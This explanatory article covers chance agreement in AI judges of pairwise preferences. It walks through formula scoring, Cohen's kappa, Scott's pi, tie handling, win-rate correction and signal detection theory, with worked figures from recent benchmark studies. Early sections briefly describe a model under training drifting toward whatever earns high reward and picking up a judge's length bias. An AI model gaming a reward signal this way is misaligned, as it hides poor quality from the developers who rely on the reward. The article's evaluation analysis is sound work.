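# Correcting for chance agreement when training and scoring AI judges on pairwise preferences

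## How can an AI judge be right by luck, and why does it matter?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the answers of other language models. Typically it reads a question and two candidate answers, then names the better one. Developers use AI judges to compare models and to provide feedback for training new ones, since paying people to read every answer is slow and expensive. But a judge that picked at random would still be right about half the time. Part of any judge's measured accuracy may therefore be due to luck, and so may part of the reward it receives during its own training.

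Lucky guesses have long been a problem in multiple-choice tests too. Examiners deal with them by penalizing wrong answers, subtracting the marks expected from guessing, and using statistical models to estimate how often a weak candidate gets a hard question right. How well these methods suit AI judges depends on how a judge reaches a correct verdict.

### From two answers to a verdict

Suppose an AI judge is given the question "Is 91 a prime number?" and two answers. Answer A is "Yes, it is odd, and neither 3 nor 5 divides it." Answer B is "No, 91 is 7 times 13, so it has divisors other than 1 and itself." The judge writes a few lines of reasoning and picks B. The evaluators then compare its verdict with the gold label, which is the verdict they treat as correct for that pair. Arithmetic determines the gold label here, which is B, so the judge scores a point.

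For many pairs, no fact determines which answer is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training models with human preferences, gives two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence of advice about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room, and the other is a formatted guide with lists of things to do tonight and every day. Neither is false. A gold label for such a pair records what one person preferred, and another person might well prefer the other answer.

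*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents each training example for a judge as a prompt $x$, two answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, and a gold label $c^\star$. Some developers also let the judge declare a tie or call the case unclear, but Hong and colleagues use a forced choice between A and B. The chance level, meaning the accuracy expected from random picking, is therefore 50%, compared with 25% if there were four options.

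### What developers do with the verdicts

In the simplest use, an evaluator scores the judge by running it on labelled pairs and reporting the share of its verdicts that match the gold labels. A developer can use that score to choose between judges or to decide whether a judge can replace human raters.

Training is the more consequential use. A reward model is any model that scores or compares answers so that developers can train another model on its output. In the basic recipe Lambert describes, developers train a language model to follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings. Lambert warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want. A model under training can drift towards whatever earns a high reward, and so pick up the reward model's flaws.

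The older kind of reward model gives each answer a single number. To fit those numbers to pairs, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and the probability depends only on the difference between them. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the answers marked as better in the gold labels.

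A generative reward model instead writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, as the judge did with 91. According to Hong and colleagues, the dominant way to train such a judge is with an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final verdict matches the gold label and 0 if it doesn't. The usual algorithms are GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and its close relatives. GRPO has the judge assess the same pair several times. Suppose it writes eight judgments of the 91 pair, and five end in B, the gold label, while three end in A. The five get a reward of 1 and the three get 0. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then makes the wording of the five more probable and that of the three less probable. If all eight end in the same verdict, they get the same reward, so the pair contributes nothing to training.

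Every word in a judgment receives the same credit, which depends only on whether the verdict is correct. If B is the correct choice, the judgment gets a credit of 1 whether the judge chose B by multiplying 7 by 13 or because B is longer, and training makes both kinds of judgment more likely.

Hong and colleagues tried to give the judge more to learn from than the verdict alone. Many preference datasets include a sentence or two in which the annotator explains the choice. The researchers showed these explanations to a copy of the judge and trained the judge itself, which never saw them, to imitate the copy word by word. Judges trained this way beat outcome-trained ones by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective questions and stayed competitive on objective ones. The explanations therefore contain useful information that the verdict alone lacks. The result doesn't establish that lucky verdicts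 held the outcome-trained judges back, since a judge can also go wrong by reasoning carefully from the wrong criterion.

### Four routes to the same correct verdict

A judge could reach B on the 91 pair in at least four ways.

The judge might do the multiplication. This ability to tell the better answer from the worse is called discrimination, and the judge would still have it if the two answers swapped places or if B were clumsily written.

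A judge that can't factor 91 might still notice that answer A's argument that 91 is prime covers divisibility by 3 and 5 but not 7. That gap is a reason to favor B, perhaps with 70% confidence, but it doesn't prove that B is right. With this partial knowledge, the judge can still be wrong, but a correct verdict is partly due to what it knew.

The judge might also favour the longer answer. Length is a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the gold label without being the reason for it. Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected problems of training on human feedback. If the better answer is longer in 65% of a benchmark's pairs, a judge that only compares lengths will score 65%.

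Finally, the judge might have no information and pick B at random. If B is correct, the judge has made a lucky guess.

Only this last route is chance in the strict sense. A random guess is right half the time on every pair, whatever the pair contains, which is why the 50% baseline is meaningful. Shortcuts aren't random, because a judge that follows one will repeat it and be right exactly where the feature matches the label. A misinformed judge can do worse than random guessing. For example, if it confidently believes that 91 is prime, its accuracy can fall to zero on pairs where the correct choice depends on whether 91 is prime.

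An accuracy figure blends all of this together. Imagine three judges that each get 60 of 100 pairs right:

| How the judge decides | Where its 60 correct verdicts come from |
|---|---|
| Recognizes the better answer in 20 pairs, flips a coin for the rest | 20 from discrimination, about 40 from lucky guesses |
| Has a faint clue on every pair, worth 60% | Partial knowledge throughout |
| Always picks the longer answer | The longer answer happens to be better in 60 pairs |

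The scores are identical, but a developer would treat the judges very differently. With the coin-flipper, the developer would try to find the 20 pairs it can judge reliably and ignore its verdicts on the rest. Several judges that each have only weak evidence might do well if their votes were pooled, provided that their errors differ. The length-counter is dangerous as a reward model, because a model trained on its verdicts would learn to write long answers.

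### Luck in a whole score

A judge can guess right by luck on a single pair, and its score over a whole benchmark also depends on sampling luck. A judge that flips a coin on 92 pairs should make about 46 lucky guesses; if it makes 52, the extra six are sampling luck. Adding pairs reduces the effect of sampling luck on the score but doesn't make lucky guesses less frequent. On 9,200 pairs, the coin-flipper would almost always score between 49% and 51%, and every correct verdict would still be a lucky guess.

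Real benchmarks can be small enough for sampling luck to be large. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI judges can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, argued over their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and reported strong confidence about. That researcher's preference is the gold label. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, while other researchers agreed with an estimated 77%.

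The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 60% of 92 that comes to

$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 92} \approx 0.051$$

and 1.96 standard errors either way give a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%. The best judge in the study only just clears a coin. Baig and colleagues report all their other models as within two standard deviations of chance, and they caution against ranking the models on so few pairs.

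Even that interval is probably too narrow. The 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so the verdicts aren't independent. Fable 5 is also the top scorer of nineteen models, and the top of any group tends to be partly lucky. Nineteen judges that each flipped one coin per pair would, on average, produce a best score of about 60%. (The comparison is somewhat generous to the coins, because Baig and colleagues averaged each model over two versions of the prompt, which evens out some noise.)

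Still, Fable 5's results show signs of real ability. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it rated the proposals one at a time. Its errors were also spread unevenly. Each proposal answers a motivating question, and in 74 of the 92 pairs the two proposals answer different questions. On those pairs, Baig and colleagues report 69%, with an interval of roughly 58% to 80% by the same formula. If the 60% and the 69% come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about 4 of the remaining 18 pairs right. Random guessing would produce a result that low less than 2% of the time.

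The models probably relied on a shortcut. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were based on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% for the other pairs, despite a rubric instruction not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Eighteen pairs are very few, and a striking split found after the fact deserves some suspicion. But a judge that scores near chance overall may well discriminate somewhat on most pairs and be misled by a habit on the rest, which makes it very different from a judge that guesses on every pair.

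The evidence that Fable 5 did worse than the researchers is stronger than the evidence that it did better than a coin. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is about two and a half standard errors, if the two scores are treated as independent. But the researchers' 77% is itself uncertain, because Baig and colleagues often had to combine the scores of two researchers who had each rated only one of the proposals. Where a single other researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers had agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both sides, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the paper's schedule, and Fable 5 wrote little and had no web search.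 If hurried labels are partly wrong, even a perfect judge would score below 100%, while a coin would still score 50%.

Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, even though Baig and colleagues place them at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. The weakest model in the study scored about 41%, but a score under 50% isn't by itself evidence of misinformation, because 95% of judges flipping coins on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60%.

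A benchmark of several thousand pairs would reduce the sampling error to a percentage point or two. But every correct verdict would still count as a 1, whether the judge recognized the better response, relied on partial knowledge or a shortcut, or simply guessed. Telling these cases apart requires evidence beyond the number of correct verdicts.

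## What do formula scoring and chance-corrected agreement subtract?

Formula scoring, the oldest correction for guessing, uses only the counts of right and wrong answers. Examiners estimate how many right answers were lucky and subtract them from the total number right. Researchers who evaluate AI judges more often use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a judge's agreement with the gold labels exceeds the agreement expected by chance. In a forced choice between two answers, the two methods usually give the same number, which can be calculated from the judge's accuracy alone.

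### The formula score

Formula scoring assumes the know-or-guess model, in which a candidate either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options. Frary (1988) sets out this model for teachers in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*.

Suppose each question has $k$ options and the candidate guesses on $G$ questions. On average, $G/k$ of those guesses are right and $G(k-1)/k$ are wrong. The examiner can't observe $G$, but under this model every wrong answer comes from a guess, and there should be one lucky guess for every $k-1$ unlucky ones. If the candidate has $W$ wrong answers, the estimated number of lucky guesses is $W/(k-1)$. Subtracting that from the number of right answers, $R$, gives an estimate of how many answers the candidate knew:

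$$\text{formula score} = R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

Blank answers count as neither right nor wrong. In one of Frary's examples, a candidate gets 25 questions right and 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank on a 50-question test with five options per question. The 12 errors suggest 15 guesses, three of them lucky, so the formula score is $25 - 3 = 22$. A candidate who guesses blindly on 40 four-option questions should get about 10 right and 30 wrong, for a formula score of $10 - 30/3 = 0$.

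With two options the formula is just right minus wrong. An AI judge that gets 72 of 100 pairs right scores $72 - 28 = 44$. If the know-or-guess model holds, the judge knew the answer for 44 pairs and guessed on 56, and half of those guesses were lucky. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a score per pair, which depends only on the accuracy $p$:

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

A coin gets 0, a perfect judge gets 1 and a judge that is always wrong gets −1. Since $2p - 1$ rises in a straight line with $p$, the correction can't change the order of any two judges. Frary points out that the same holds for any test on which nobody leaves a blank. He considers this of little practical importance, because candidates almost always skip something when examiners use formula scoring. But a judge in a forced choice can't skip, so what is a curiosity in schools is the normal case for AI judges. (Letting the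 judge abstain would change that.)

The correction doesn't remove luck either. Frary calls the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer, and notes that a lucky candidate does as well relative to the others under formula scoring as without it. For a judge, the rescaling doubles both the distance from chance and the standard error, so the evidence that the judge does better than chance is exactly as strong as before. For example, Fable 5's score of 60% on the TASTE benchmark becomes 0.20, and its 95% interval of about 50% to 70% becomes about 0 to 0.40.

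The three judges described earlier each got 60 of 100 pairs right and have a formula score of 20, but only the coin-flipper recognizes the better answer on exactly 20 pairs.

### Cohen's kappa

Kappa compares two raters, here the judge and the gold labels. Let $p_o$ be the share of pairs on which they agree. Let $p_e$ be the share on which they would agree by chance, if the judge used each verdict as often as it does now but without any connection to the gold labels. Then

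$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = g_A j_A + g_B j_B$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the shares of gold labels that are A and B, and $j_A$ and $j_B$ are the shares of the judge's verdicts. The numerator is the agreement above chance, and the denominator is the most that it could be.

If the gold label is A for half of the pairs, then $p_e = \tfrac{1}{2} j_A + \tfrac{1}{2} j_B = \tfrac{1}{2}$, because the judge's two shares add up to 1. This is true even of a judge that strongly prefers one position. Since $p_o$ is simply the judge's accuracy,

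$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/2}{1/2} = 2p - 1$$

which is the formula score per pair. The judge with 72 correct verdicts gets a kappa of 0.44.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) compares AI judges with human votes. On pairs where both the human and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B picked a winner, they agreed 73.0% of the time. The kappa was 0.459, close to the 0.46 that the identity gives.

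The same paper also uses Randolph's kappa, which fixes the chance level at $1/k$ instead of estimating it from the labels. This kappa, $(p - 1/k)/(1 - 1/k)$, equals the formula score per question for any number of options $k$.

### Skewed labels

The two methods give different results when one gold label is much more common than the other. Suppose the gold label is A for 90 of 100 pairs. One judge always answers A, and another is right on 80 of the 90 A pairs and 8 of the 10 B pairs.

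| Judge | Accuracy | Formula score per pair | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Right on 80 of 90 A pairs and 8 of 10 B pairs | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Accuracy and the formula score both favor the always-A judge, which never reads the answers. Kappa reverses the order because it accounts for how often the judge gives each verdict. The always-A judge would agree with 90% of these labels by chance, so its 90% accuracy gives it a kappa of 0.

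In pairwise judging, though, A and B are only positions, so an evaluator can usually prevent the skew by shuffling the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe an extreme case. The standard software for testing generative judges on RewardBench, a collection of chosen and rejected answers, always puts the chosen answer in position A. The chance agreement then equals the judge's accuracy, and kappa is 0 for every judge, however good. The test can't distinguish a good judge from one that always answers A, so a kappa of 0 here doesn't show that the judge is guessing. When Norman and colleagues randomized the positions, they got kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

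Shuffling doesn't help when the judges mostly give the same verdict. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well AI judges grade the tool calls of AI agents. When the judges saw a correct reference, pairs of judges agreed 79.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.419. Without the reference, agreement rose to 92.6%, but kappa rose only to 0.559. The paper attributes the higher agreement to a prompt that narrowed the range of verdicts, not to real consensus. The averages imply that chance agreement rose from about 64% to 83%, which accounts for most of the apparent improvement.

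### Scott's pi and judges with habits

Scott's pi has the same form as Cohen's kappa but a different chance term. Instead of multiplying each rater's own share, it averages the two raters' shares of each label and squares the average:

$$p_e = \left(\frac{g_A + j_A}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{g_B + j_B}{2}\right)^2$$

The two coefficients are equal when the judge and the gold labels use A equally often. Otherwise pi is lower. Suppose the gold labels are balanced and a judge answers A on 70 of 100 pairs, getting 72 right. Its kappa is 0.44. Averaging its answer shares with those of the gold labels gives 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so its chance agreement under pi is 0.52 and its pi is about 0.417. A judge that gets 71 right and answers A on 51 pairs has a pi of 0.42. Pi ranks this less accurate judge slightly higher because the other judge favors one position. In the skewed example above, the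 always-A judge has a pi of about −0.05.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) made an early case for using pi with AI judges in *Judging the Judges*. Their judges marked single answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect instead of comparing pairs, so a judge's leaning is leniency or strictness, which shuffling can't remove. The researchers object that Cohen's chance term adjusts for differences in how often the two raters use each label, although those differences are part of what an evaluator wants to measure.

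One study compared eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules with human markers, on nine models' answers to 400 questions. Almost every judge had high raw agreement with the humans, so raw agreement did little to separate the judges. Llama 3 8B agreed with humans on more than 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. Some judges with over 90% agreement still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the score given by human markers. When pi was above 0.80, the difference was at most about 5 points.

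These results support correcting for skew more clearly than they support choosing pi over kappa. The formula for pi in the paper's appendix contains Cohen's chance term, so some of the reported values may be kappas. A judge with a higher pi also didn't always rank the models better. Mistral 7B had a pi of 0.66, and its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. Llama 3 70B had a higher pi (0.88) but a lower rank correlation (0.93).

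Thakur and colleagues also fitted a version of the know-or-guess model, in which the judge applies the marking criteria with probability $P_c$ and otherwise tosses a coin that may be biased. Solving for $P_c$ gives

$$P_c = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. Across the judges, $P_c$ and pi had a correlation of 0.98, but this is mostly arithmetic and so is weak support for the model. When half of the answers are correct, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so $P_c$ is again $2p - 1$. Any judge would produce a similar match, whether or not it guesses.

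### Ties as a third verdict

If the judge may also declare a tie, there are three verdicts, and random picking is right a third of the time. An evaluator must then decide whether to keep or drop ties, and this choice affects more than the chance level.

MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions with human preferences between models' answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on it 66% of the time with ties included and 85% without them. Correcting for chance levels of one third and one half lowers these figures to 0.49 and 0.70. They still differ because they describe different comparisons. Dropping ties removed 484 of the 1,343 votes, all ones where the human or GPT-4 had no clear preference.

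*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* reports an even wider gap for Llama 3.3 70B, whose kappa falls from 0.459 on decisive pairs to 0.147 when ties count as a third class. Raw agreement with ties included is only 43.8%. The human voters declared ties in about 40% of the comparisons.

Counting a tie as agreement with any verdict can inflate agreement, because a judge that always declared a tie would agree with every other judge. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) uses GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to judge generated interviews. In one comparison, their agreement was 86.5% under this rule and 30.5% when a tie had to match a tie.

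Even with strict matching, frequent ties can inflate agreement. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used kappa to measure agreement between AI judges on where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. Average kappas between judges were about 0.4. When the advertisement carried no label, the best of eight frontier models matched the human verdict on 50.3% of comparisons. That would be about chance level in a forced choice between two answers, but with three possible verdicts it gives a formula score of about 0.25.

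### Does chance explain a 34-point gap?

The largest study of chance correction for AI judges is *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench (whose labels record which answer is objectively correct). For each judge, they subtracted kappa from accuracy and called the difference "kappa deflation". It ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points on MT-Bench, and averaged 23.7 points on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench (the paper also gives 10.4, but the individual judges' figures average 10.2).

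They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate, and that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the size of the gap to MT-Bench's balanced mix of A, B and tie labels, which they say raises chance agreement.

Rearranging the definition of kappa gives a way to test this explanation:

$$p_o - \kappa = (1 - p_o) \times \frac{p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

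The gap is the judge's error rate multiplied by a factor that depends on chance agreement. At $p_e = 0.5$ the factor is 1, and the gap is simply the error rate. With three equally common labels, $p_e$ is one third and the gap is half the error rate. Applying the formula to the averages over all 21 judges shows what chance agreement each benchmark's gap would require:

| Benchmark | Mean error rate | Mean gap | Chance agreement needed |
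|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 17.0 points | 38.6 points | 0.70 |
| JudgeBench | 20.9 points | 23.7 points | 0.53 |
| RewardBench | 8.8 points | 10.2 points | 0.54 |

On JudgeBench and RewardBench, the gap between accuracy and the chance-corrected score is close to the error rate, as expected with two answers to choose from. Every imperfect judge has such a gap, and a developer learns little from it beyond what the accuracy already shows.

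The MT-Bench figures don't fit the explanation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap between accuracy (0.849) and kappa (0.511), and even that gap implies chance agreement of about 0.69. Balanced labels lower chance agreement rather than raise it. With three balanced labels, chance agreement would be 0.33, and the same accuracy would give a kappa of 0.77, a gap of under 8 points. With only two labels, chance agreement of 0.69 would mean that about 81% of the labels favored the same position, but Norman and colleagues describe the labels as balanced. They don't report the label counts.

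A likelier explanation for most of the 34-point gap is that the two figures cover different sets of pairs. The study's accuracy leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, but its kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% raw agreement, almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. The accuracy of 0.849 matches their 85% without ties. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its main title with Thakur and colleagues' paper, treats ties as their own class on 400 MT-Bench pairs and reports a similar best kappa of 0.549.

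JudgeBench shows a smaller sign of the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher accuracy than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). If accuracy and kappa covered the same forced choices with balanced labels, Gemini's kappa would be about 0.93 and Claude's about 0.91, in the same order as their accuracies.

An earlier paper, *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), has a similar puzzle. It reports that human raters on MT-Bench agreed 82.7% of the time but had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478. Alpha is a relative of pi that can handle more than two raters. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, which would have to be about 67%. For GPT-4 and humans on the same benchmark, it reports 67.1% agreement and an alpha of 0.396, which imply chance agreement of about 46%. Different handling of ties could also produce that pattern.

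Norman and colleagues are still right to recommend reporting kappa as a guard against skewed labels. But 85% agreement on decisive, balanced pairs gives a kappa of 0.70, not 0.48. An evaluator who reports both agreement and kappa should calculate them on the same pairs and publish how often each label occurs.

### Correcting a win rate

Evaluators often care less about the judge than about the models it compares. They commonly summarize a model's performance by its win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers that model's answer to an opponent's. The judge's errors distort this figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct it with a method that epidemiologists have used for imperfect screening tests since 1978.

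Let $\theta$ be the win rate that human raters would give the model. When humans prefer the model's answer, the judge agrees with probability $q_1$, its sensitivity. When humans prefer the opponent's, the judge agrees with probability $q_0$, its specificity. The judge's verdicts for the model are a mixture of correct ones and mistakes, so the expected raw win rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

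Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected win rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 prefers a model in 60% of pairs. The corrected win rate is $(0.6 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 - 1) = 0.5$, so the model is only as good as its opponents, although the judge's win rate made it look clearly better. In 100 pairs, humans would prefer the model in 50. The judge correctly counts 45 of those as wins and wrongly counts 15 of the 50 losses as wins, for a total of 60.

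The formula score is a special case of this equation, with "the judge knows the answer" in place of "humans prefer the model". If known answers are always right ($q_1 = 1$) and unknown ones are right with probability $1/k$ ($1 - q_0 = 1/k$), the equation becomes $(p - 1/k)/(1 - 1/k)$. Formula scoring uses assumed error rates, while Lee and colleagues measure theirs on a sample of pairs with human labels.

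That sample is expensive, and its size limits the precision of the result. In the example above, 100 human-labelled wins and 100 losses would leave a 95% interval of about 9 points either way, however many verdicts the AI judge gave. The evaluator could also skip the AI judge and estimate the win rate directly from the human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before using it can give a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, and none was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

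If a judge had the same error rates for every model, this correction too would leave the ranking unchanged. In practice the error rates vary between models, so the correction can change the ranking, for better or worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena in 100 random splits of the data, using 10% of the pairs to measure the error rates. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never reproduced the full human ranking, while the corrected ones did so in 37 splits. With GPT-4.1, the correction reduced the number of successful splits from 86 to 46, because the small sample gave noisy estimates of the error rates. When the sample was increased to 40% of the pairs, the correction raised GPT-4.1's number from 61 to 75.

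The method also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the human-labelled sample as in the pairs being scored, although the share of wins can differ. A judge that favors long answers could easily break this assumption. Its sensitivity would be high for a wordy model and low for a terse one, so error rates measured on one would give the wrong correction for the other. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for short and long answers, which requires enough human labels in each group.

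## Do judges either know the answer or guess at random?

If a judge is right on 76% of pairs, formula scoring implies that it knew 52% of the answers. This depends on the know-or-guess model, in which the judge either knows the answer or guesses at random. Lord (1974) called that model "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*. He still thought that formula scoring could be the better method, but on a different assumption about which questions people leave blank.

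### What people leave blank

The 1988 dissertation *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* states the premise that, under formula scoring, examinees omit only the questions on which they would otherwise guess completely at random. This is a weaker assumption than know-or-guess, because examinees may have partial knowledge of the questions they do answer.

If judges either know the answer or guess at random, leaving a question blank instead of guessing removes noise without changing the expected score. With two options, a guess is equally likely to gain or lose a point, while a blank always scores 0. The total from 20 guesses also averages 0, but has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A judge that must choose an option can't avoid this noise by leaving questions blank.

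Researchers tested whether people either know the answer or guess at random by checking how well they did on questions they had omitted or felt ignorant about. The results, which Frary summarizes, conflict. Cross and Frary found in 1977 that people beat chance on omitted questions, and that their gains were related to personality. Rowley and Traub reported the same year that people who believed themselves totally ignorant could still do better than chance. Angoff and Schrader used large samples and concluded in 1984 that people would score only at chance on the questions they omitted. Albanese reanalyzed their data two years later and found that people beat chance in one phase of the study. The 1988 dissertation also investigated whether misinformation could offset the harm of omitting too much, since a person who would have answered wrongly gains by leaving the question blank.

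True-false tests are the closest human parallel to pairwise judging because both have two options. *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* (1999) reports on two such tests for second- and third-year medical students at Maastricht University. The students first answered "true", "false" or "don't know", then replaced every "don't know" with "true" or "false". The replacements were correct 4.5% more often than expected from random guessing in one test, and 5.9% more often in the other.

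These figures are most likely percentage points, which would mean accuracies of 54.5% and 55.9%. The study reports that right-minus-wrong scores differed by 2.5% and 3.4% between the two scoring methods. At 54.5% accuracy, each answer that replaced a "don't know" adds 0.09 points on average, so the students must have marked about 28% of the questions "don't know". The same calculation gives 29% for the second test. If the figures were instead percentages of the 50% chance rate, the students would have marked more than half of each exam "don't know".

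The students therefore knew slightly more than they thought. The bias against those who were reluctant to guess was small compared with the 11% standard deviation of the scores. Formula scores were also more reliable, at 0.72 against 0.66 in one test and 0.74 against 0.66 in the other. Lord's premise was false in Maastricht, but it was accurate enough that letting students omit answers removed some noise. The premise can be much less accurate for AI judges. In an experiment discussed later, judges forced to choose between answers they had scored equally were right 78.5% of the time.

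*Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (Freeman, 1952) had already listed several reasons to distrust the mathematical model, such as partial knowledge, the ability to rule out some options, habits of favoring certain positions, and differences in people's willingness to gamble. With only two options, ruling one out settles the question, so partial knowledge can only be a leaning towards one answer. Position habits cause little error in the formula if the evaluator shuffles the answers, because a judge that picks A whenever it has no idea will still be right half the time.

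### When errors are not failed guesses

Misinformation distorts the formula's score more, because the formula treats every wrong answer as a failed guess and subtracts one lucky guess for each. If a judge knows the better answer on 60 of 100 pairs, is misinformed on 20 and guesses at random on the other 20, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average, for a formula score of 40. The formula subtracts 30 lucky guesses, but the judge made only 10. The uncorrected score of 70 is closer to the 60 pairs the judge knows than the corrected score is.

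If $K$ is the number of pairs the judge knows, $M$ the number on which it is misinformed and $G$ the number on which it guesses, then on average

$$R - W = \left(K + \tfrac{G}{2}\right) - \left(M + \tfrac{G}{2}\right) = K - M$$

The formula score therefore measures knowledge minus misinformation, which makes it a poor estimate of how much a judge knows. It may still be a sensible way to grade a judge, since a confident error can do more harm than a random guess.

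Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, analyzed six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice questions. Under all six, misinformation led to a lower expected score than complete ignorance. One method penalized examinees most for believing that a particular wrong option was correct, and two others penalized them most for being sure only that the correct option was wrong, but these beliefs are the same in a forced choice between two answers.

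Wainer (1981), in *Are We Correct for Guessing in the Wrong Direction?*, argued that traditional corrections tend to penalize the test-taker, gave substantive and statistical reasons for changing the direction of most corrections, and discussed an intermediate procedure. The example of the judge with 70 correct verdicts shows one way a correction can make an estimate worse. But the right adjustment depends on how many of the errors come from misinformation, which can't be determined from the number of errors alone.

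### Graded evidence

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, assumes that a judge has evidence of varying strength, rather than either knowing the answer or guessing. Suppose the judge forms a noisy estimate of each answer's quality and picks the answer with the higher estimate. The estimates for better and worse answers follow two overlapping bell curves with the same spread. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime").

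The difference between the two estimates has an average of $d'$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, because both estimates contribute noise. The judge is right whenever the difference favors the better answer, so

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. When $d' = 1$, this is $\Phi(0.707)$, or 76%. The Bradley-Terry model is also graded, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

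| Accuracy on pairs | Share of answers known, under know-or-guess | $d'$, under signal detection theory |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.36 |
| 76% | 52% | 1.00 |
| 85% | 70% | 1.47 |
| 95% | 90% | 2.33 |

Any accuracy from 50% upwards fits both models, and both rank judges in the same order, so an evaluator can't choose between them from accuracy alone. But the models can differ on how much a developer would gain by combining judges. Suppose four judges are each right on 76% of pairs. If their evidence is graded and their noise is independent, averaging their estimates doubles $d'$ to 2 and raises accuracy to 92%. If all four know the same 52% of the answers and guess at random on the rest, pooling their votes leaves accuracy at 76%.

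Psychologists have compared the two accounts by varying how readily people report a faint signal. In the high-threshold model, psychology's version of know-or-guess, a person either detects the signal or guesses. If $p$ is the share of signals that the person detects, the hit rate (how often the person reports a signal that is there) depends on the false alarm rate (how often the person reports one that isn't):

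$$\text{hit rate} = p + (1 - p) \times \text{false alarm rate}$$

The model predicts a straight line, but a text from the National Academies explains that real experiments produce a bowed curve, which is one of the grounds for rejecting the model. Threshold models are still used in memory research, however. *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* notes that researchers still use a version with two thresholds, and *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* lists continuous models as one of three major families.

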